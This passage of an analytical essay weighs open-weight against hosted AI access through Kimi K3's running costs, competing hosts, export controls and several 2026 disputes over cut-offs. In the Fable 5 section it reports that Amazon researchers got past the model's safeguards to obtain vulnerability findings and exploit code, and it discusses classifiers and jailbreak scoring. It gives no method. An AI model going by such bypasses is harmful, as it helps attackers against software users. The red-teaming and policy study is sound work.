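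Under hosted access, the provider has that power in practice because it sets the rules. Shevlane argues that open release doesn't pass this power on to users. If a community later wants a common rule, such as a ban on models impersonating real people, it can't easily apply the rule to copies on private machines. He concludes that the only way to distribute the provider's power is to keep controlled access and put it under wider governance.

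He is right that downloading a model gives nobody a vote, but neither does using today's hosted models. He is therefore comparing a freedom people can have now with a share of power that someone would first have to create.

Hohfeld's scheme also includes immunities: a person has an immunity when somebody else lacks the power to change their legal position. Someone who holds a model's weights has a practical immunity from the developer's controls. A licence may still set conditions on them and a legislature may outlaw a use, but these rules have to be enforced against each holder separately.

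If many people have this immunity, no company can decide alone who may use the model. This disperses power by limiting what the powerful can do, but it doesn't give people a new way to make decisions together.

### Who gains most

Shevlane's second reason is that he expects many AI technologies to strengthen those who already have legal authority, data and money, even when everyone has the technology. He draws what he calls a crude analogy with modern handcuffs. Making them widely available doesn't distribute the power to make arrests more evenly, because the law permits police officers to make arrests and handcuffs make the job easier. Similarly, an employee can't come into work and ask to use an AI surveillance system on their boss.

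Truthout made a similar argument about open weights in 2026. Individuals may run smaller models, but corporations and government agencies have the data centres, private records and specialists to adapt a model and connect it to their own systems. An open model that helps an independent researcher can therefore also help an agency monitor and classify people.

The analogy is convincing for uses that depend on authority, such as policing or managing workers. It is weaker for uses where skill is scarce. In a dispute, a tenant may gain more from a model that explains housing law than a landlord who already employs a lawyer would.

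Who gains also depends on who had a comparable model before. Suppose that without AI a large company can do 100 units of work a month and a small one can do 1, and that using a model adds 20 per cent. If both start using it, the ratio stays at 100 to 1. If only the large company has the staff to use it, the ratio rises to 120 to 1. But if the large company already had such a model, the ratio was 120 to 1 before the release and falls to 100 to 1 once the small company uses the released model.

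The last case is plausible for the strongest models, because large companies and governments can negotiate special access or build their own. The second case is plausible wherever a model needs expensive machines and expert staff. Distributing weights may still help weaker users despite both doubts, but the handcuffs argument shows that this help depends on what other resources they have.

### The threat of leaving

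Open weights can restrain a provider even if few of its customers ever use them. Suppose a hosted model is worth V a year to a customer. The best alternative is worth A and costs c to run, and switching would cost s. The customer gains by leaving once the provider's price exceeds:

V − A + c + s

If the hosted model is worth $100,000 to a customer, a downloadable alternative is worth $90,000 and costs $10,000 to run, and switching costs $15,000, the provider can charge up to $35,000. Without the alternative, it could charge up to $100,000. The customer is $65,000 better off without having downloaded anything. An unwelcome condition, such as longer storage of prompts, works like a price increase, so the option to switch limits these conditions too.

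This restraint protects some customers better than others. If a provider offers everyone the same terms, it must keep them good enough for the customers most likely to leave, and the rest benefit too. But a provider that negotiates with customers separately can limit its concessions to those who have an alternative. Anthropic's 2026 concessions on data storage fit this pattern, since they went to business customers and not to individual subscribers, though nobody has shown that open models were the reason.

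The formula also describes gradual pressure better than a sudden cut-off, which does damage before the customer can switch. Even a willing customer may not be able to switch in the middle of a task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns that the model's output quality may become highly unstable if a user switches to it from another model mid-session.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

An exit option is of little use to a customer who can't run the alternative. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the open-weight model at the centre of the July argument in Washington, is a good test because it is nearly as capable as the best closed models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters.

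Moonshot releases Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits for each weight, or 1.4 terabytes in total. Nvidia's H200, a specialised processor (GPU) for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them would be just enough to hold the weights. But MXFP4 also stores a scaling factor for each block of weights, and the model includes a component for reading images. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the full download at 1,560.94 gigabytes (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). Holding that takes twelve H200s, and users' conversations need additional working memory.

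Hyperstack's method cannot use twelve GPUs, however. It gives each GPU an equal slice of every layer, so the number of GPUs must divide evenly into two of the model's internal dimensions, 96 and 7,168. Only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 do. The next workable number of H200s is therefore sixteen, and a user's report posted on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes that arrangement.

The model needs all this memory even though it uses little of it at a time. K3 contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and activates 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Each token therefore uses 104 billion parameters, less than 4 per cent of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. A person who bought the hardware for private use would leave most of it idle most of the time, while a host can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

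According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of popular software for serving models, the easiest way to run K3 is on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs or eight of AMD's MI355X. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026), drawing on Reuters, puts the US price of an eight-GPU B300 server at about $550,000. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026) gives $300,000 to $350,000. The higher figure looks more realistic, because IntuitionLabs also prices a single B300 at about $53,000, so eight would cost about $424,000 without the rest of the server.

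Renting avoids the upfront cost. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists such a machine from $40,228 a month. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour, at a "spot" rate that lets the cloud company take the machines back when it needs them. A more compressed version, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, is cheaper to run because it fits on eight H200s, though such compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

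| Hardware for K3 | Total memory | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s, 2.5-bit version | 1.1 TB | $320,000 to $420,000 to buy |
| Eight B300s | 2.3 TB | $550,000 to buy, or $40,000 a month to rent |
| Sixteen H200s | 2.3 TB | $640,000 to $840,000 to buy |
| Thirty-two H100s | 2.7 TB | $47,000 a month to rent at the spot rate |
| Sixty-four B300s | 18.4 TB | $4.4 million to buy |

The last row reflects Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more accelerators for serving the model efficiently. An organisation serving only its own staff needs far fewer. With 1,000 users, it would pay about $40 per user each month for the rented B300 machine, plus the wages of whoever keeps it running. A university or a hospital group could afford the total, but a village clinic or a volunteer programmer could not.

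People with less money can run only weaker models on their own hardware. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model scores three points below the best closed one, but Mozilla puts the best model that runs on a single GPU 23 points below the top. In Mozilla's survey of developers, the most common challenge of using open models was high infrastructure or computing costs, named by 27 per cent. Only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough.

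### Competing hosts

Small users don't need to own the hardware if several companies run the same model and compete for their business. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that on the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven hosts were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. At those prices, a clinic that sends a million tokens a month and gets 200,000 back would pay $6 a month. About 6,700 such clinics would cover the rent on DataPacket's machine.

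Prompts and software that work with one host should mostly work with another, because the weights are the same. In the earlier formula, V and A are nearly equal and s is small. A host therefore has little power to impose bad terms, even though it can read prompts and close accounts just as Anthropic can.

Competition between hosts helps attackers as well as lawful customers. Suppose there are seven hosts, and each independently refuses 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of lawful customers. An attacker who tried all seven would find a willing host about 52 per cent of the time, while a lawful customer who did the same would be refused by all of them only once in ten million times. In practice the refusals wouldn't be independent, because hosts may use the same filters or receive the same government order.

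A model's maker may also keep some control over the hosts. Willison quotes a clause in K3's licence that applies to businesses selling access to models. If such a business and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says almost all cloud platforms exceed it. Companies can still run K3 internally without paying. In Hohfeld's terms, these companies have a freedom, while Moonshot keeps a power over most of the hosts that smaller users rely on. Mistral's licence for Large 4 similarly reserves the sale of hosted access.

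These agreements also give governments something to regulate. Peter Harrell, a former official in the Biden administration, has argued that American courts might treat a downloaded model as exempt "information", which the government would find hard to prohibit. A contract with a Chinese company is much more clearly a transaction. Interconnected points out that the Commerce Department could try to block such transactions under a rule on technology from foreign adversaries, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. American hosts might then have to drop K3 all at once, and the clinic and everyone else who rents the model would lose it. The government would find it much harder to stop an organisation that already runs its own copy.

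Seven hosts are therefore a good protection against an unreasonable host, but a poor one against Moonshot or the American government.

### Who supplies open models

The exit option also depends on someone continuing to publish good models, and few organisations can afford to train them. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China.

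Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish weights, and those reasons can change. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) connects their approach partly to American export controls, which limited their access to advanced chips. By publishing weights, they get help from developers worldwide in improving their models. Interconnected reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, and that the company then opened later generations. Moonshot also lacks the computing power to serve all its customers, and had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch, so it needs other hosts, though it might not if it had more money. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, has experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only through that business.

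Meta has changed its policy on releasing model weights twice. It published the weights of its Llama models for years, and many companies built on them. In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark as Llama's successor but did not release its weights, Axios reported. In August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models, according to Hindustan Times. People who had built on Llama kept their copies throughout. But they had no say in whether Meta would publish a successor, and if they had predicted its policy from its record, they would have been wrong in both April and August.

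Holders of the weights can't easily produce the next model themselves. According to NVIDIA's page for K3, Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much training data it used or how it collected and labelled the data. Other companies can fine-tune K3, but they can't repeat its training from what Moonshot has published, and few could afford to.

How quickly would the exit option lose its value if publication stopped? Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. It estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months and that closed models double their task length every 5.5 months. At present, closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If nobody published a better open model for a year and closed models kept improving at the same rate, the lag would grow to 16.4 months and the ratio to about 8:

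2^(16.4 / 5.5) ≈ 7.9

This is a rough extrapolation from what Mozilla describes as a simplified reproduction of METR's measurements. If it holds, a year-old open model might be a poor alternative for a programmer who competes with users of the newest models. A farmer who uses a model to diagnose cassava disease would lose much less by using one, because the task doesn't change much from year to year.

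More suppliers with different motives would make the exit option more durable. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A supplier like this depends on continued government funding, but it doesn't need its model to attract cloud customers.

### What the 88 per cent figure measures

Supporters of open weights often cite the claim that three providers handle about 88 per cent of American companies' AI use through APIs. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) takes this figure from an estimate in a 2025 report on generative AI in companies by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, presumably one of the three providers along with OpenAI and Google, so it has an interest in how large they appear.

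The figure also leaves out consumers, companies elsewhere and products still in development, and it may miss organisations that run an open model on their own machines. It predates K3.

OpenRouter's figures are very different, but they aren't representative either. Its customers have chosen a service designed for switching between models, while a large bank is more likely to sign a contract with one provider. Both sets of figures can be right if developers who shop around have largely moved to open models and big companies have not. That would mean the exit option exists, but many of the organisations with the most to lose haven't prepared to use it.

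A provider can have a large market share without having much power over its customers. A company that uses one of the three providers can threaten to switch to another, and this may restrain prices well enough. Being able to switch gives little protection against the American government, which has authority over all three if they are the companies they appear to be. Open models, especially foreign ones, matter more for protection against governments than for price.

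### Who owns the computing power

Truthout's main objection is that the public gets access to a corporate product without owning or governing the infrastructure behind it. This would apply even if many laboratories published models and hundreds of hosts competed to run them, because nearly all of them would still depend on a few companies for chips and data centres. Nvidia leads the market for advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing.

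David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that even the most open AI systems don't by themselves democratise the field, because computing power, data and skilled labour stay concentrated. Large companies can benefit from openness, since outsiders improve the systems and tools those companies build their products on.

Recent prices support the claim that computing power is scarce. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median rent for the newest group of GPUs at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024. Some of the increase may reflect a changing mix of chips and providers. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares trying to rent a cluster of GPUs to trying to buy drugs.

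But the market for renting chips is less concentrated than the market for making them. Sarı's index covers 75 providers. IntuitionLabs found that specialist providers charged between $1.99 and $6.79 an hour for one GPU, while the three largest clouds charged between $6.88 and $14.24. A customer Amazon refuses can often rent elsewhere for less. Nvidia could refuse to sell someone new chips, but the chips they already own would keep working.

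Governments can exploit the concentration in chip-making more easily. The Next Web reports that an eight-GPU B300 server costs about $1 million in China, nearly double the American price, partly because the United States has tightened enforcement of its export rules. The American government can't recall K3 from a Chinese hospital, but it can raise the price of the Nvidia hardware the hospital needs to run it. Chinese chipmakers are replacing some of the American supply. IntuitionLabs cites a forecast that Huawei and Cambricon will supply 56 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the share of Nvidia and AMD falls from 34 per cent to 21. This shift reduces American power over Chinese users, but it may make them more dependent on companies their own government can command.

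Open weights and computing power are both necessary for someone who wants to run an existing model. A hospital that rents GPUs to run an open model can copy the files to another cloud provider if the first one drops the hospital as a customer. It can't do this with a closed model, however many GPUs it finds. But it can't run even an open model without GPUs.

The critics have a stronger case about future models. Whoever can afford to train the next generation of models decides what those models can do and whether anyone else gets the weights. Permission to publish weights doesn't change who can afford the training. Public spending on computing power could, and the July signatories asked for wider access to computing power. Truthout suspects that such spending would mostly build markets for private companies. A government could reduce that risk by requiring anyone who trains a model on public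 machines to release the weights, data and code, as the Swiss consortium did, at least when the model passes safety tests for dangerous capabilities.

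## How providers and governments have used the power to cut off access

Contracts and export laws set out what providers and governments may do to users of a hosted model, and several disputes in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of how they use those powers. In the largest, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two new models away from foreigners, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

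### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

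NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so he was probably not simply trying to damage the company. The government may also have asked for his view. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a source who told Politico that officials had sought Amazon's feedback on Fable.

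Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei told them that the flaw was narrow and did not let people use the model without restrictions. The talks failed, and Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

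The two sides describe those 24 hours differently. A senior White House official said export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". An official complained that the company's handling of vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Someone who knew Anthropic's side of the talks gave Fortune a different account, in which officials abruptly set a 90-minute deadline for withdrawing the model and had not mentioned a threat to national security before then. Anthropic says that the directive contained no details of the concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

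Both accounts could be true. Officials may have pleaded with the company for a day without showing it why they were so worried, and Anthropic may have treated a final warning as a technical argument. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this and said the White House had never mentioned it to the company. Outsiders can't check the suspicion, but if it was right, the government's haste is easier to understand.

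The order covered only foreigners, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is but not their nationality, so a Canadian living in Texas looks like any other customer there. Many requests also come from customers' software, on behalf of people Anthropic has never dealt with. The company therefore disabled both models for all its customers.

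Foreign users may have benefited because Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. If it had known, only foreigners could have lost access to Fable, perhaps for longer, because fewer American companies would have wanted the order lifted. Identity checks help a provider find malicious users, but they also make it easier for a government to cut off the citizens of a particular country.

### What customers lost

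Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If 1,000 of them had been using Amazon's method to carry out attacks (a made-up number that is probably too high), the order would have cut off at least 200,000 people for each attacker it stopped.

Most of those people did not lose much. Fable had been available for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The consequences were more serious for some businesses. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, the order mattered especially to those whose software adopts the latest model automatically. The firm suggested that clients find every internal tool, sales platform or automated agent that could send requests to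 Fable and consider disabling or rerouting each one. Switching to Opus 4.8 could also take time, because a company might have to check whether its promises to customers or its industry's rules allowed the change.

The order was meant to protect computer networks, but for two weeks it took Mythos 5 away from partners who used it to find and repair flaws in important software. They had no equal substitute. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at this work than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

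Customers could change models, but they had nobody to appeal to. The government had addressed its order to Anthropic, whose commercial terms allow it to suspend customers' service for legal reasons without compensating them for their losses. Anthropic, by contrast, negotiated with the Commerce Department for more than two weeks.

Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation said the order "was not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research (Reuters, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*). Reuters noted that some experts who favour export controls on advanced AI were also puzzled that the order treated allies and adversaries alike.

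### Whether the order prevented attacks

Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified for Amazon's researchers. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of them. If these results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could get the same help elsewhere, and the jailbreak added almost no risk.

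The company ran these tests itself and had a large financial interest in the outcome. However, the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later examined Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they did, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide recall.

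The best argument for the order is that Fable and Mythos shared an underlying model, and on 11 June nobody could be sure that a method which exposed minor abilities wouldn't soon expose serious ones. That argument holds however dangerous Amazon's examples were. The usual argument for hosted access is that a provider can cut off a model first and investigate afterwards. This worked as intended in the sense that Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone at once.

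That argument supports a short suspension much better than a long one. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had compared Amazon's results with what other models could do, and government researchers could presumably have repeated the comparison within days. Fable was unavailable for 19 days. The longer the suspension lasted, the more the government needed evidence of a danger specific to Fable, and none has become public.

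Anthropic also objected that developers would have to stop releasing new models if every narrow jailbreak were a reason for a recall. Independent testing supports this, since the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious, in every system it tested up to late 2025. A government that wants to recall models over jailbreaks therefore needs a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough.

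After the suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find out about it. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic described it as essentially a request to read some code and fix the flaws. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the standard, so the companies would partly be writing the rules for recalling their own models.

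### What the government got in return

The government restored access in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small group of partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Selected US organisations | No customers |
| 1 July | Selected US organisations, with talks continuing about others | The public, in the United States and abroad |

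*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations, including large companies and government agencies, could get Mythos back on 26 June. Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer. The government allowed selected Americans to use the more dangerous version of the model while Fable, the other version, was unavailable even to harmless users. This makes sense if officials trusted those organisations, but it shows how quickly an order against misuse can turn into a government list of approved users.

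Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Fable's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and Anthropic says Amazon's technique only got into this margin. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which makes Fable slightly less useful to programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

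Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments built on earlier cooperation. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back licensing requirements if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to *Anthropic Export Controls*, an article on The AZB, a minor news site. Officials can therefore use the threat of another suspension to influence models Anthropic has not yet built.

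Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Pressure without an order

The White House influenced who could use Mythos before it issued any order. Anthropic announced a preview of the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access to about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure. It then proposed adding about 70 more. *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, reports that officials told the company they opposed the plan because of security concerns. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve about 120 organisations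 without making the model less useful to the government.

The security concern was reasonable because Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos. But the 70 organisations would have used the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, and keeping them out left those systems less well defended. Nobody has measured how carefully those organisations would have guarded their accounts, so it is unclear whether the White House prevented more attacks than it allowed.

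The government was a customer for the same scarce service as the organisations it wanted to keep out, so the concern about computing power is unrelated to misuse. The government could press Anthropic to put its needs first in a way no other customer could.

This kind of pressure attracts little attention because people who have never had access don't experience a refusal as losing it. The 70 organisations apparently had no formal decision to challenge and may not have known that officials had objected to them. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for about as many organisations as Anthropic had proposed in April, so the opposition may have delayed wider access more than prevented it.

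OpenAI faced similar pressure in June. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI released the model on those terms on 26 June, but said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default". This was a request, not an order, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic face consequences for refusing a request.

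For several days at the end of June, most companies could not use the newest model from either Anthropic or OpenAI. Competition between American providers let them switch away from any one company, but it did not protect them from a decision by the American government. They could still use both companies' older models, which were probably enough for most purposes.

### Cut-offs over who owns the customer

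OpenAI used its power over access in a dispute with another company. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, completed its $60 billion purchase of the programming tool Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would end the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models to its users. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, giving Cursor 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

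OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

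OpenAI evidently didn't consider Cursor's users dangerous, because it offered to keep serving them in other ways. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that users could connect their own OpenAI account to Cursor, at extra cost and without features such as autocomplete, or install Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, inside it. Neither option would have stopped a malicious user from writing malware. OpenAI may have had good reason to worry that SpaceX would copy its models, but it also stood to gain if programmers moved to Codex.

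Cursor's users were in a strong position because the tool also offered models from Anthropic and others. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 per cent and said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Cursor should have taken the clause on a change of owner as a warning that it could not fully rely on that neutrality.

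The cut-off never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the deal brings the GPT-6 family to the tool, along with stronger protections against forbidden use. The companies have published almost nothing about those protections, and OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI might want more revenue before going public, but this is unconfirmed.

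Even so, the threat caused some disruption, as an empty threat can when customers have to prepare for it. Cursor couldn't offer new OpenAI models under its old contract after August, and its users had to plan for a cut-off that might come in November.

In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China. It already blocked access from inside China, and the new rule extended the ban to Chinese-owned subsidiaries anywhere. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to support the military or train competing models.

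These risks are real, but ownership is a crude way to identify the companies that pose them. A Chinese-owned toy company in Singapore lost access along with any company that worked for the Chinese army, and couldn't regain it by showing that it had done nothing wrong. The companies Anthropic was most worried about could get around the ban, for example with the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba and others allegedly used to copy Claude. The rule probably made copying slower and more expensive, and it let Anthropic close an account as soon as it discovered the owner. But law-abiding companies were more likely to obey the rule than companies prepared to create thousands of false identities.

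### A provider's limits on the Pentagon

A provider can also use its control over a model to restrain a government. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company in response, according to AFP's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The company sued, and Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive. By April, the dispute had led to two court cases, so one ruling did not necessarily settle it.

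Anthropic restricted what the Pentagon could do with its model but did not cut off access. It made this decision by itself, because it considered the prohibited uses unacceptable even for an elected government. It is unclear whether the restriction prevented any harm, because the Pentagon could look for a less scrupulous supplier. One company's refusal prevents more harm if its rivals have similar rules or weaker models.

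People disagree about whether a company should have this kind of power. Some argue that elected politicians should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier with a monopoly on some capability could otherwise set military policy without anyone having voted for it. On the other hand, a government that wants to watch its own citizens is unlikely to pass a law against doing so, and a company that refuses to help may be one of the few obstacles. The disagreement is easier to settle when the rule affects only one supplier, because the government can buy elsewhere and the company can keep its principles, but much harder when no other supplier can meet the government's needs.

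The Pentagon had far better recourse than an ordinary customer. It could cancel contracts, exclude Anthropic from its supply chain and defend its decisions in court. Anthropic had a good remedy too, because the Pentagon had made a formal decision that a judge could review. But no court ruled on the Fable order before the government lifted it, and nobody could sue over a White House official's informal objection to 70 new Mythos users.

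Reuters noted that the Fable order came just as the earlier dispute between Anthropic and the administration seemed to be easing. There is no direct evidence that officials were punishing the company for its refusal, and Amazon's warning is enough to explain the order. But some people may still suspect punishment, and such suspicions are hard to dismiss when a government gives no detailed reasons for an order.

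The dispute with the Pentagon also shows a developer's power to refuse military uses of its model, which open weights would take away. A military that downloads a capable model can use it for surveillance or weapons without asking the developer, just as a dissident who downloads one can in practice ignore a provider's rules.

### How far the cases generalise

The few disputes in the news are not a fair sample of the occasions on which people lose access. Anthropic alone bans millions of accounts a year, but journalists report on disputes that involve a famous model or a rich company, and rarely hear about a freelance programmer who loses an account by mistake. All of the disputes in the news involve Anthropic or OpenAI, and most took place under one American administration in a single year, so they provide very little evidence of how a Chinese provider or a European government would behave.

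Anthropic restored Fable and OpenAI made a new deal with SpaceX, but two cases are weak evidence that cut-offs are usually temporary. Even if half of all such disputes ended in permanent loss, two chosen at random would both end well one time in four. These two were not a random sample either, because they involved customers and companies with enough money and influence to make a settlement worthwhile. The ban on Chinese-owned firms shows that a provider can exclude less influential customers for much longer.

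Researchers also cannot tell from these cases how many attacks the controls prevented. To estimate the effect of the Fable order, they would need to know how attackers behaved before, during and after the suspension, including those who used open models on their own computers. Even then, 19 days in June might be too short to distinguish a real fall in attacks from random variation.

The cases show that an order aimed at foreigners can cut off Americans too, that officials can restrict access without a formal decision, and that a company can threaten customers because of who bought their supplier. One clear example is enough to show that each of these can happen, but not how often it will happen again.

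### The debate over Kimi K3

One of the models that reproduced Amazon's results, Kimi K2.7, came from Moonshot, which published the weights of the much stronger Kimi K3 a few weeks later. American officials then debated whether to restrict Chinese open models, and some talked of sanctions. By then, anyone with enough storage could have downloaded K3, and no American order could restrict access to those copies as the Commerce Department had restricted access to Fable.

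The government could have acted against K3 in several ways, each of which would have left some people using it.

| Target of an American order | What the order could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| American companies that host K3 | Access for their customers | Hosting by foreign companies |
| American download sites | New downloads from those sites | Existing copies, and downloads from foreign sites |
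| American businesses that run K3 | Use by businesses that obey the law | Use by criminals, and by businesses abroad |
| Moonshot | Transactions with American companies, and perhaps some future releases | Use of the weights it has already published |

The Fable order cut off both lawful and malicious users. A ban on K3 would mainly affect lawful users, such as hospitals, because criminals would not delete their copies. It would therefore be a poor substitute for a recall, though it might still serve other purposes, such as reducing dependence on Chinese technology.

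Supporters of open weights can reasonably see this as protection. A foreign hospital that ran K3 on its own machines didn't have to worry that an American official would cut off its access. Opponents can see it as a danger, because the government has no equivalent of the 12 June order for K3, however good its evidence.

A ban on hosting would still make some misuse harder. K3 needs a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most attackers would have to rent access from somebody else. An American ban would push them towards hosts in other countries, where they could continue until the host or its own government stopped them.

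## Hosted access with the decisions shared or constrained

A provider can keep a model on its own servers and still give up some of its discretion over who uses it. It can let somebody else set the rules, allow appeals to an outside body, stop reading its customers' conversations or let other companies run the model. Providers have done little of this so far. They have mostly sorted users into tiers, which gives some people much wider access but still leaves the provider to choose those people.

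### Tiers that providers run

Because Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, Anthropic can widen someone's access by relaxing filters, without training another model. At first Anthropic chose who could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The early users included the US National Security Agency, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. By December, individuals with a paid plan could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has had three tiers since 6 October. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

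| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, with a decision in about two days |
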